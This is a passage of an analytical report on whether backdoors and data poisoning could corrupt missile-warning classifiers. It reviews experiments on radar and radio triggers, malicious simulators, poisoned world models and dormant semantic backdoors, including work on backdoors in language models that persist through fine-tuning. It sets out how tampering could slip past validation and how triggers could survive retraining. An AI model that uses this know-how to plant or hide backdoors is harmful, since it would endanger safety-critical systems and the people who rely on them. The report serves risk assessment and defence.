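Hou and colleagues also proposed a defense designed around the properties of speckle. They argue that speckle helps an attacker by hiding the trigger and by making honest participants' updates vary so much that ordinary defenses flag them as attacks. Seven existing defenses reduced the attack's success rate from 88.5% to between 10.7% and 42.1%. The new defense reduced it to 3.2%, and the defended model was slightly more accurate on clean data than the undefended one.

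This result is encouraging, but the designers of the defense also chose the attacks, and the attacks' success rate rose to 10.2% when three in ten participants were malicious. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate below 3% for what appears to be a similar attack, so the exact figure is uncertain. Nobody seems to have tested the defense against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to get around it.

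Both studies used real radar images, but the researchers added the triggers afterward with software. Neither team tested a trigger by placing a physical object on the ground and imaging it with radar.

### Short-range radar

Bi, Singha and colleagues did use physical triggers to attack a radar that recognizes hand movements. Their paper, *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, is hosted by Arizona State University, and the US Army Research Laboratory was among the sponsors. The radar operates at 76 to 81 gigahertz, and its classifier takes in a sequence of 32 heat maps that show the distance and direction of whatever is moving.

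Three people performed six movements, such as pushing and swiping, at 12 positions within two meters of the radar. A model trained on the resulting 8,640 recordings was right 99.4% of the time. The attacker is one of several people who supply training data and has no access to the developer's computers. The trigger was a small object worn on the body. The team recorded the original training data in a dormitory hallway and carried out the attack in a classroom, so the trigger had to work in a room where no training data had been recorded.

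The attack succeeded in 84% of attempts to make the model mistake a movement for its mirror image, such as a push for a pull. For less similar movements, the success rate was above 60% in one case and 70% in another. Hiding the object under clothing made almost no difference. Bi and colleagues repeated each of the main experiments 30 times and averaged the results, which makes the figures more reliable than those from a single training run.

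The attacks needed a lot of poisoned data, though. These results are for an injection rate of 40%, and it isn't clear whether that means 40% of all the training recordings or only of those for one movement. Accuracy on clean data was about 95% for one pair of movements and 90% for another. A developer who expected 99% would probably investigate, even without suspecting an attack.

The attacker also had to know how the victim's system was designed. Bi and colleagues used that knowledge to build a substitute model, which helped them decide how to poison the recordings. Without this preparation, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 48%. Keeping a model's design secret might therefore reduce the risk considerably, but would not eliminate it. Bi and colleagues suggested defenses, such as training a second model to spot triggers, but tested none.

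### How close is this to missile warning?

The table gives the main result of each experiment for which detailed figures were reported. For Tang and colleagues, it shows the version in which the attacker could change labels.

| Study | Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Defenses tested | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated radio signals, two types | 20% | Nearly 100% | Few errors except in heavy noise | One, which worked | No |
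| Tang and colleagues, modulation | 98,304 recorded radio signals | Up to 10% | 100% | 92.1–92.5% (92.5% if unpoisoned) | Two, which failed | Recordings only |
| Tang and colleagues, device identification | 2.5 million recorded radio signals | Up to 10% | 99.3–99.6% | 97.7–98.6% (98.2% if unpoisoned) | Two, which failed | Recordings only |
| Salmi and Bogucka, first paper | 10,000 simulated radio signals | 5% | About 95% | Within about 2% of the clean model | Three, which failed | No |
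| Salmi and Bogucka, second paper | 100,000 simulated radio signals | Not reported | 69–80% | Close to the clean model | Three, reported to have failed | No |
| Hou and colleagues | MSTAR radar images | 10% of malicious participants' data | 88.5% | 91.2% (about 95% if unpoisoned) | Eight, which cut success to 3–42% | Recordings only |
| Bi and colleagues | 8,640 radar recordings of hand movements | 40% | 84% | 90–95% (99.4% if unpoisoned) | None | Yes |

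The experiments suggest that models trained on radio and radar recordings are no less vulnerable to backdoors than models trained on photographs. Backdoors worked in several kinds of data and many kinds of model. Noise in the recordings did not seem to drown out the triggers, and it sometimes helped the attacker.

These published results are much weaker evidence of how likely such an attack would be to succeed against a real warning system. Researchers publish attacks that work, and a 95% success rate means that the attack worked 95% of the time after they had tuned it, on a dataset they picked, with the access they assumed an attacker would have.

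The attacker's access is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and an attack on an early-warning model. Huang's team assumed that the victim trained on a public dataset, which is implausible for a model that learns from classified satellite archives. The other assumptions are easier to imagine in a defense program. Tang's corrupt employee could work for a contractor that trains the model, and Bi's data supplier could be a company that delivers recordings or simulated scenes. But an attacker would first have to get one of these jobs or break into the network, and the experiments assume this has already happened.

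The inputs also differ, because False Track Reduction uses track features calculated from raw sensor data. A trigger in the raw data would have to survive those calculations. An attacker who could edit the training features directly would avoid this problem during training, but not in operation, when the features come from a real object. FORGE may contain models that work on raw sensor data, which would be closer to the ones in these experiments.

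The experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because their classes were mostly of similar size. MSTAR has 233 to 299 training images of each vehicle, and Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of signals with each label. Launches are probably much rarer in a warning model's training data, and rare classes take fewer poisoned examples to corrupt.

The limited variety in the data is a more serious problem than the size of the datasets. MSTAR is tiny, but the larger radio datasets are at least comparable in size to the roughly 100,000 tracks in the Space Force's proof-of-concept study. The biggest contains millions of recordings, but they come from 16 radios two feet from the receiver. Because the conditions were nearly identical, the recordings contain much less variety than you would expect from so many, while a warning satellite has to deal with different missiles, weather and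 viewing angles.

Distance also makes the trigger harder to deliver. In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, a cooperative person stood within two meters of the radar. A warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 kilometers above the Earth's surface, and a missile appears to its sensors as a small point of light. The trigger would have to be visible at that range and appear at the right moment.

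The same attack success rate could be too low to hide a large missile attack but more than high enough to fake a small one. Suppose a backdoor hid 95% of triggered launches, and a country fired 200 missiles with the trigger. On average, the model would still correctly identify ten of them, which is ample reason for a crew to raise the alarm. A backdoor that made harmless objects look like missiles might need only a few successes to cause alarm.

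The largest gap in the evidence is the apparent lack of any public backdoor experiment on infrared missile detection. The Space Force could run one without much difficulty by poisoning a copy of its archive of tracks, training a model on that copy and testing it. It may already have done so in secret. Until someone publishes a result, estimates for infrared models have to rest on experiments with radio signals and with radar data on parked tanks and hand gestures.

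## Can a tampered simulator corrupt the models trained on it?

In most of the experiments on radio and radar classifiers, the attacker altered only some of the examples. Someone who tampers with a simulator can alter every example it produces, along with the labels. Researchers have shown that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor, but only in software that controls robots or plays video games. No one seems to have published a test on a missile-warning classifier.

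### How a simulator makes a labeled example

The best-documented simulator of infrared warning data is the Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool (ASSET). The Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school, began developing it in 2015 to support student research. Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation* lists FORGE and Next-Gen OPIR among the programs ASSET now supports, and AI training among its uses. Even developers with access to classified data reportedly use ASSET for up to 90% of their work. This makes it fairly likely that FORGE's learned components were trained on ASSET data, but doesn't establish it.

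Companies without security clearances depend on synthetic data even more. A Space Force technology lab gives them an unclassified synthetic dataset in place of secret satellite reports, according to Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps*.

A physics-based simulator builds an example in stages. For a satellite watching a missile launch, they would be roughly these:

1. The simulator calculates the missile's trajectory from its thrust, weight and launch angle.
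2. It works out how much infrared radiation the exhaust plume emits toward the satellite. If the missile is foreign, somebody has to estimate this.
3. It subtracts the radiation that the atmosphere absorbs, which is greatest while the missile is low.
4. It adds a background of land, sea and cloud, all of which emit heat and reflect sunlight.
5. It imitates the sensor, including blur from the optics and noise from the detector. Fernandez (2019), in *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors*, wrote the part of ASSET that models the detector and its electronics.
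6. It saves the image with a label that records what is in the scene and where.

A radar simulator models an echo instead of a plume. Salsa, a French program that makes synthetic aperture radar images, traces simulated rays as they bounce between a 3D model of a vehicle and the ground.

Simulated training data is appealing in large part because its labels come from the simulator's settings instead of an analyst's judgment, so nobody needs to check them as long as the simulator hasn't been tampered with.

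### Why one wrong setting is hard to see

Suppose a model has to tell launches from sunlight glinting off clouds by brightness alone. In reality, glints never exceed 70 units, and launches of a certain missile are spread evenly between 80 and 120. A model trained on accurate data puts the dividing line at 75, halfway between the two ranges, and classifies every event correctly.

If an attacker raises the simulator's plume brightness by 25%, simulated launches range from 100 to 150 instead of 80 to 120. A model trained on them sets its detection threshold at 85 and misses the one in eight real launches that fall between 80 and 85. It still scores 100% when the developers test it on new simulated launches, because those are too bright as well.

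Searching the dataset for odd records wouldn't reveal the tampering. Filters for poisoned data usually compare each example with the others and assume that most are sound. Here every launch is wrong by the same proportion, so none stands out. Rerunning the simulator wouldn't reveal the tampering either. A rerun would expose an edited file, because the new image would differ from the stored one, but a tampered simulator makes the same wrong image every time.

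Simulators contain many numbers that somebody had to choose. Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, generated 972,000 infrared images of ships from ten 3D models. They gave each ship's surfaces random temperatures and made the exhaust funnels about 40 degrees hotter on average. They chose the ranges for the sea and sky arbitrarily, to cover what was feasible. Choosing values this way is normal practice, so a reviewer who found a strange one would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

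Small changes to such numbers can affect a model's accuracy. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on real ones. They generated the set of 21,600 training images repeatedly, changing only the ground under the vehicles. Accuracy on real images ranged from 82.3% to 86.4% across nine kinds of rough ground. It fell to 79.4% with perfectly flat ground, and to 77.9% when the simulator left out reflections between vehicle and ground.

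The rough surfaces that gave the best and worst accuracy differed by only two millimeters in typical bump height, although the bumps were also closer together in the better one. Both surfaces are plausible for a field, so an attacker who replaced the better one with the worse would have lowered the model's accuracy by four points without entering an unreasonable value. That loss is modest and was spread over all the vehicles. A saboteur would presumably want a more specific error, such as a wrong signature for one type of missile.

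Camus and colleagues also found that mixing all nine surfaces in training was a partial remedy. Individual models trained this way averaged 86.5%, as good as the best single surface, without anyone having to know which surface was right. Varying the settings at random is called domain randomization. It should also limit the harm from one bad value, as long as the attacker doesn't control the range of values.

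A simulator can also go wrong because of its inputs. For *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), researchers collected 2,000 background pictures from the web and built 20,000 infrared-like scenes with Blender, a free 3D program. They also used FLUX, an image generator designed mainly for visible light. ASSET's supply chain is surely better guarded, but it also has outside inputs. In *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET*, Menezes, Coughlin and colleagues (2023) found that the simulator needed more accurate data on how surfaces reflect light than anyone had, and developed two machine-learning methods to address this. If ASSET uses the output of these methods, a warning model could learn from scenes partly produced by another trained model, whose training data would also need to be verified.

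### Simulators that plant backdoors

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a malicious simulator. The test involved reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting in a simulated world and collecting rewards. Earlier attacks of this kind required access to the rewards. In this one, the attacker supplies only the simulator and can neither see nor change the rewards, which the victim calculates separately.

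In the attack, the simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues as usual. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for a few steps, which normally leads to a poor reward. The agent therefore learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger. Because the trigger is rare, the agent also learns its proper task.

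The attack success rate was between 92% and 99% on three simulated robot-control tasks, with the trigger in 1% of time steps. It was at least 97% on four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed nearly the same as unpoisoned ones.

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two of the poisoned agents onto real robots with depth cameras. One drove across an intersection without hitting another vehicle, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was in view. The other carried a ball to a table, but turned sharply and dropped the ball when the trigger was present. As far as they know, this was the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent had caused harmful behavior in a physical robot.

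The robot trials demonstrated the attack, however, but did not measure how often it works. The paper gives success rates of 92% and 93% under the heading "real-world environments", but those figures come from the simulated versions of the two tasks. The team had also designed the simulations to be nearly identical to the real settings, which made the transfer easier.

A simulator that makes training data for a warning classifier also produces the labels, so an attacker who tampered with it could put a trigger in a few scenes and label them however they liked. A classifier takes no actions that the simulator could penalize, but with control of the labels the attacker wouldn't need penalties. Attackers in some of the radio experiments could also change labels, and those attacks mostly worked. Corrupting a classifier may therefore be easier than the attack Rathbun and colleagues tested, though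 nobody has demonstrated it with a warning simulator.

#### Learned simulators

Some simulators, called world models, are neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes after each action. Developers can then train or run a controller on their predictions. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if someone downloads a world model with a backdoor. The victim in their experiments uses only clean data and never sees the trigger.

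One of the two kinds of controller tested was a planner, which chooses each move by searching through the world model's predictions. On four tasks, planners using the poisoned world model succeeded between 67% and 87% of the time on clean inputs, at most eight percentage points less than with a clean world model. When the trigger appeared, their success rate fell to between 1% and 29%.

The second kind learns a fixed policy from imagined experience. In a task where a simulated figure has to walk, the controller scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. The trigger also cut the score from 445 to 40 when the victim trained the figure to run, a goal the attacker had not prepared for, although it no longer produced exactly the intended movement.

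The attack was sometimes detectable. A four-legged robot scored about a quarter lower on clean inputs with the poisoned world model than with an unpoisoned one, a drop that a careful developer with a clean model for comparison would notice. Riaño and colleagues applied their triggers only within the simulation or to the image data, and did not test a physical trigger in front of a camera.

A more basic difference also keeps these results from applying directly to warning data. The part of the world model that interprets images stays in the finished system, where it recognizes the trigger, but a simulator like ASSET only produces training examples and isn't used when the warning model runs. The experiment is closer to a contractor building a warning model on top of a pretrained network from another supplier.

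#### Digital twins of a nuclear plant

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes an attack on models trained with data from a nuclear reactor simulator. The models were digital twins, which imitate a machine closely enough to help monitor or control it. One detected malfunctions from 70 plant variables, another judged whether a steam generator was running steadily, and a third forecast the flow of water through the generator. The laboratory's partners at Georgia Tech had built a testbed with the simulator, an industrial controller and a training database.

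The attacker was a hypothetical third party with access to the plant's control network during a shutdown. They set every feedwater flow value in the training database to the maximum, then let the models retrain. The forecaster's average error while reactor power was changing rose about 25-fold in a version that engineers had tuned by hand and about 500-fold in one that software had tuned. The software-tuned version overestimated the flow by 210 kilograms a second. The other two models barely changed, so the malfunction detector gave no warning.

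A control system that relied on the forecast might let the steam generator run low on water or shut the reactor down needlessly. Spirito and Lamb point out that safety systems would compensate and that the most plausible outcome would be a shutdown and an investigation.

This experiment is useful mainly because it shows one corrupted variable ruining one model while neighboring models appeared to work normally. It did not test a tampered simulator, since the attacker edited stored data after the simulator had produced them, and it did not test a backdoor with a trigger. The attacker also held a flow reading at its maximum, a crude change that anyone who plotted the data would see.

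### The sim-to-real gap

Models trained on simulated data usually do worse on real data, even without tampering. This sim-to-real gap can help an attacker, because ordinary errors can hide a deliberate one, but it can also stop a planted behavior from working.

The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE radar dataset in 2019, largely to study the gap between simulated and real images. It pairs about 1,300 real images of ten vehicles with simulated images from the same angles. But *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the simulated ground is still a uniform rough surface, so its speckle and brightness differ noticeably from those of real ground.

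Other researchers had trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on its real ones. But SAMPLE's creators had worked hard to match each simulated vehicle to the real one, which few military developers could do for an enemy's equipment. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) removed some of SAMPLE's advantages by using vehicles that weren't perfectly centered and, for two of them, a 3D model that didn't match the vehicle the radar had seen. The best existing method then reached 49%, about 41 points lower than on the original dataset. Randomly shifting the training images raised the best result to 66%.

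The choice of simulator matters too. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) gave Salsa and an older program, MOCEM, the same 3D models and materials, then trained one set of classifiers on each program's output. They found the simulated images hard to tell from real ones by eye, but the two sets of classifiers differed by almost six points on real data.

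The gap can be much larger for infrared models. Westlake and colleagues tested their ship detector on a real infrared video of a frigate. They measured its F-score, which combines how many ships a model finds with how many of its detections are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Test on real data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, closely matched | SAMPLE radar images | Almost 95% accuracy |
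| SAMPLE, less closely matched | SAMPLE radar images | 49–66% accuracy |
| MOCEM | MSTAR radar images | 80.6% accuracy |
| Salsa | MSTAR radar images | 86.4% accuracy |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | MSTAR radar images | 87.9% accuracy |
| Simulated infrared ships | One infrared video | F-score 0.42 |
| The same, with ordinary photographs | One infrared video | F-score 0.50 |
| The same, with photographs altered to resemble infrared | One infrared video | F-score 0.96 |

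The jump from 0.42 to 0.96 came from about 8,000 pictures from the internet, with no real infrared images in the training set. The gain is impressive, but a single video of one ship can't show how the detector would perform in other weather or on other ships. All three versions of the detector, including the one that failed on the real video, had scored well on their own simulated training images.

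Developers used the ASSET simulator to prepare the processing software for a wide-field infrared satellite sensor before its launch in 2022. Space Systems Command reported that the software needed "only minimal adjustments" once real data arrived, which saved more than six months. The command gave no error rates and didn't say how much of the software was machine learning.

#### How the gap helps and hinders an attacker

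If scores can differ by almost six points between two untampered simulators, a tampered one that lowers the score by three points will not stand out. A developer who saw the loss would probably attribute it to inaccurate physics in the simulator and try to improve that. Developers also can't treat every unrealistic feature as suspicious, because some add them on purpose. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) worked on detecting vehicles in infrared images from angles that the real training images didn't cover. Adding synthetic images raised the detection score from about 90% to 94.6%. Editing the 3D models to make some parts more realistic and others less so raised it to 96.1%.

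Rathbun and colleagues similarly argue that much of what their malicious simulator does to plant a backdoor resembles domain randomization, so an attacker could hide it among legitimate random changes.

The gap between simulation and reality can also defeat the attack. A model might learn to respond to a simulated trigger but fail to recognize it through a real sensor with different noise and blur. If a classifier's accuracy can drop from about 90% to 49% because the vehicles are off-center and two of the 3D models are wrong, a backdoor could be just as fragile. The robot demonstrations show that a trigger can survive the move from simulation to reality, but only in a room that the simulation closely copied. An attacker who wanted to fake or hide a missile attack would have to make the trigger work on the real system without testing it there first.

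The better the simulator, the less reason developers have to retrain the model heavily on real data, and light retraining may leave a backdoor in place. In experiments by Riaño and colleagues, moderate retraining on clean data left the triggered failure intact, while retraining aggressive enough to remove it badly damaged normal performance. Good simulators are still preferable, because a warning model that performs poorly on real launches is a more certain danger than one that might contain a backdoor.

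### What official approval of a simulator would catch

Defense Department Instruction 5000.61 requires verification, validation and accreditation of simulations. Verification means checking that the software does what its specification says. Validation means determining how closely the results match the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a particular purpose.

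Verification is the stage most likely to expose planted code, since it can involve someone reading the code. For the same reason, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection can fail. A false value for plume brightness is harder to find by reading the code, because the software would work as specified and only the number would be wrong.

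Validation could catch a wrong plume value if someone has measured the real plume. *Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing* (2017) compared ASSET's output with laboratory data, among other checks. Such comparisons are good evidence about the simulated sensor and common backgrounds, but they can't verify the simulated plume of a foreign missile that nobody has observed.

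Tampering can go undetected when validators have only a few real measurements. Suppose a missile's brightness varies by about 20% from one flight to the next, and validators have recordings of five flights. Their estimate of the average brightness would be uncertain by about 9% (20% divided by the square root of five), so they couldn't distinguish a 10% change to the simulator's value from chance variation.

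A change that applies only in certain conditions is even easier to miss. If it affects 1% of the simulator's conditions and validators compare 50 randomly chosen conditions with reality, they have about a 40% chance of testing at least one affected condition. If it applies only to scenes with no real counterpart, such as hundreds of missiles rising together, they have no chance of detecting it through such comparisons. Pentagon testers have raised related concerns about the simulations used for missile defense.

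Validation can also fail because the reference data share a source with the simulator. If an intelligence agency estimates a missile's thrust and plume, engineers may enter those estimates in the simulator, and validators may later compare its output with the same estimates. The two will agree even if the estimates are wrong. One of ASSET's sponsors has been the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which studies foreign missiles, according to the Air Force Institute of Technology's *AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool*. The center is a sensible source for missile estimates, but if the simulator uses them, validators would need reference data from another source.

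Comparing two simulators has the same weakness. MOCEM and Salsa calculate radar echoes differently, so a comparison might reveal tampering in one of those calculations. But the same French company develops both. They also used the same 3D models in the experiment, so a false model of a tank would have made the output of both simulators wrong.

Developers who lack enough real examples to check a simulator sometimes judge it by how well the model trained on it performs. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) trained a model on simulated gas plumes to find real ones in satellite data. There were too few labeled real plumes to check the simulated ones thoroughly, so the researchers cited the model's success on real observations as evidence that the simulation must be realistic. That is reasonable for methane, since satellites observe real leaks all the time. But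 this test wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor also does well on ordinary data. Nor can it be run for a mass missile attack, because there are no real observations of one.

Tests on simulated data alone are even weaker. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) points out that some earlier studies inserted the same simulated plume into several backgrounds, or several plumes into the same background. If these overlapping images appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by memorizing them.

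Accreditation applies only to a stated purpose and to the version that officials examined. A simulator good enough for comparing satellite designs may not be good enough for teaching a classifier what an attack looks like. ASSET's developers also keep adding sensors, targets and threats, and each unreviewed addition is an opportunity for error or tampering. Digital signatures could show whether anyone had changed the code since its approval, but not whether the approved values were accurate.

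The best safeguard against a shared source is to keep some real measurements away from the people who build the simulator. Camus and colleagues did this in a second test of their 2025 method, which used different targets and a different radar. The team that made the synthetic images and trained the classifiers never saw the real test images, and the results were similar to those on MSTAR. The Space Force could do the same with its decades of recordings of ordinary missile launches.

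## Could a backdoor stay inactive until a real nuclear attack?

Validators have no real mass attack to compare with simulated ones, so they could miss tampering that affects only the simulated attacks. The most worrying way to exploit this would be a backdoor triggered by the attack itself, which would let the model work normally for years and fail only once the missiles were in the air. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from the Israeli research institute INSS, calls this dormant poisoning, because the manipulation can stay inactive until a crisis or a specific trigger. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a military version, in which a poisoned model passes every test, gains operators' trust, and then fails to respond to warning signals under conditions the attacker chose.

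The argument depends on five claims:

1. A model can learn to misbehave in circumstances that arise by themselves, so nobody has to insert a mark into its inputs.
2. Those circumstances occur in a large attack but not in peacetime.
3. The developers' tests either leave the circumstances out or include them with false labels.
4. The behavior survives every update between the poisoning and the attack.
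5. The real attack looks enough like the poisoned examples to set the behavior off.

Experiments on image classifiers strongly support the claim about natural circumstances, and the claim about tests follows from how developers usually build tests. It is much less certain that the behavior would survive for years and that a real attack would then trigger it. An attacker who makes one of these claims more likely to be true may make another less likely.

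### Triggers that arise naturally

In most backdoor experiments, the attacker adds a mark to the model's input. A backdoor that stayed inactive until a real attack would need a semantic trigger, which *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes as a feature that can occur in an unmodified input, such as an unusual car color or a certain combination of words.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and left the correct "cat" labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.

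In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) planted working backdoors without editing any pictures. They searched ImageNet and another public dataset for objects that often appear together, and found triggers that included a pair of jeans. They then changed the labels on photographs that contained both objects.

The closest match to a dormant backdoor is in Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. They poisoned ten-class image classifiers by adding an entire category of unrelated pictures to one class, so the trigger was a type of scene that the ordinary data lacked. The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pictures. With one network design, accuracy was 96%, and 92% of new pictures from the extra category activated the poisoned class. In clean models, the same pictures activated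 that class no more often than chance.

Unrelated pictures look out of place in a photo collection, so Berta and colleagues assume that whoever builds the model adds them deliberately. Simulated attack scenes would be easier to hide, because a warning model's training data is supposed to include them. A reviewer who has never seen data from a real attack would have to notice that a scene or its label was wrong.

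A combination of ordinary features can also act as a trigger, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead in *CIS-BA*. But the more features a trigger combines, the more training examples a model needs to learn it.

### Passing the tests

Testers can't learn how a model behaves during a large attack from a test set that contains no scenes of one. Including such scenes can make the test worse if they come from the same corrupted source as the training data.

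Suppose a simulator produces 10,000 scenes, 100 of which show a mass attack with a false label. If the developers randomly set aside 1,000 scenes for testing, about ten of them will be mislabeled. A poisoned model that gives the false answer on those ten is marked correct, while a sound model that gives the true answer is marked wrong and scores about one percentage point lower, so the developers would have a reason to prefer the poisoned model.

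Test scenes from an independent source would avoid this problem, but they would still have to include the circumstances that activate the backdoor. More testing doesn't guarantee detection, because theorists have constructed backdoors that no practical amount of testing can find.

Staying inactive in peacetime is harder for a backdoor than passing a test. The trigger has to be rare, or the model can't stay accurate on ordinary inputs. The backdoor also has to respond only to its trigger, and the ones that Berta and colleagues planted often did not. When they showed the poisoned models unfamiliar pictures unrelated to the backdoor, the models often assigned those to the poisoned class too.

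Warning sensors regularly record unfamiliar events, such as launches of new rockets or faults in the sensors themselves. A backdoor that responded to unfamiliar events in general could therefore produce errors long before any attack. Operators could notice these errors, but they might well blame gaps in the model's training data and ask for more data instead of looking for tampering.

### Surviving retraining

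A warning model might be updated many times before any attack. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) studied how updates affect a backdoor. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and poisoned 10% of the data once. They then updated each model repeatedly with clean data that changed a little each time, for example by rotating the digits another four degrees.

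The attack success rate started at about 99% and declined with further updates, faster when the data changed more between them. Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than ones planted during an update. When the learning rate rose steeply and then fell back during each update, a single clean update was usually enough to push the success rate below 50%, with almost no loss of normal accuracy.

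An attacker can, however, design a backdoor to survive updates. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that existing backdoors in language models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean training, while one they designed to last kept more than 99%. They chose its trigger so that learning the normal task would also reinforce the backdoor. Their attacker trains the model before release and can use almost any string of words as the trigger, which is far more choice than an attacker would have if the trigger had to be a real missile attack.

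Developers may also replace a model instead of updating it, for example through distillation, in which a new model learns to copy the old one's answers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors pass to the new model when distillation uses only clean images. Four attacks with artificial triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time on the old models and less than 1% of the time on the new ones.

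Lee and colleagues then built backdoors around visual patterns that already recur in ordinary images. These still worked between 95% and 99% of the time after distillation, because the clean images contained the patterns and the new model learned from the old model's wrong answers to them. When the team removed the attacker's target class from the distillation data, the success rate fell to zero.

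The natural patterns survived distillation because they were common, but common patterns also appear in normal use, which is a problem for anyone planning a dormant backdoor. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues relabeled 3% or 5% of the training images, which lowered the old models' accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points. In one version of the attack, relabeling only 1% did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the pattern still appeared in about one ordinary image in a hundred. A condition that occurs only in a nuclear attack would be missing from clean peacetime data, like the artificial triggers that distillation removed.

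Ordinary retraining removes backdoors less thoroughly than distillation because it starts from the poisoned model. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived several stages of clean training. A dormant backdoor could therefore outlast some updates, but it would be unlikely to pass to a new model that learned only from clean data.

The results of all these experiments depend on the later data being clean. If corrupted attack scenes stay in the archive, developers will teach the behavior again each time they retrain, even if they start with a new model. Li and colleagues found that repeated poisoning made backdoors last longer. Developers of warning models have good reason to keep their simulated attack scenes, because they have no real ones to replace them. Corrupted data are therefore more likely than a corrupted model to remain a danger for many years.

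Replacing the sensors would change the model's input, so stored images made for the old satellites might no longer be useful. But engineers would probably use the same simulator to make new images. A false value in the simulator could then carry over to the new system, although a trigger that depended on details of the old sensor might not.

### Recognizing the real event

The backdoor also has to respond to what the sensors record during a real nuclear attack, which will differ from the examples the model learned from. Small differences can disable a trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, planted a backdoor by adding a small square to the corner of each poisoned picture. When they moved the square by two or three pixels, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Making the square darker also sharply weakened the attack.

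In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a modern object detector. They trained the detector with a trigger in the top left corner of each image, then tested the trigger in 144 positions across the image. On average, the trigger worked about 4% of the time. Changing its size also made it work less often.

Tests with real objects and cameras had similar problems. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), triggers with a fixed pattern became unreliable as the camera's angle changed and its distance varied between one and five meters. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a face printed on a T-shirt as the trigger, which worked better when the camera was closer.

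Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven different objects and used each object as the trigger for a face recognition model. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects worked at least 98% of the time on one type of network. The seventh, a pair of earrings, worked only 69% of the time because the model relied little on anything outside the face. When the team moved a bandana off the face, its success rate fell from 98% to 72%, so a trigger evidently has to appear in the part of the image the model relies on.

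However, attackers have overcome many of these problems by training on more varied examples. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank their poisoned pictures during training, the trigger worked in photographs of printed images, where it had failed without these changes. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several angles and inserted it into the training images at different sizes and positions. *Detector Collapse* made its attack more reliable by using a real basketball as the trigger.

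Some natural triggers were very reliable. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) reports success rates of about 100% in most of its real-world scenes, including some at long distance and extreme camera angles. Its tests covered up to 19 videos and 11,800 frames. In *CIS-BA*, the success rate was near 100% in most conditions and fell by only about 5% at more extreme angles and longer distances.

The experiments by Wenger, Passanati and colleagues also suggest that a simulated trigger can work in reality. The researchers digitally added sunglasses and bandanas to the training photographs, and people wearing real ones set off the backdoor about as often as edited pictures did. Anyone who poisoned the simulated attack scenes used to train a warning model would be relying on the same kind of transfer from simulation to reality.

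But these researchers knew what their trigger looked like. They could put a mug or a pair of sunglasses in front of a camera, see whether the trigger worked, and change it if it didn't. Someone targeting a warning model would have to predict what a satellite would record during a real nuclear attack, which no satellite has ever recorded, and how other software would process the data before it reached the model. Even the defender's engineers, who have full access to the sensors, find this difficult.

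A government planning to launch the missiles could more easily build a backdoor that stays inactive until a real attack, because it would know more about the attack than the defender would. Another country, or a group hoping to cause a false alarm, would not have that advantage. None of them could be sure how the sensors would perform during a nuclear war.

Small errors in an attacker's predictions of what a real attack would look like could stop a narrow trigger from working. The attacker could allow for such errors by tying the behavior to a wide range of attack scenes, but a broad trigger is more likely to respond to something harmless in peacetime or to be discovered in an independent test.

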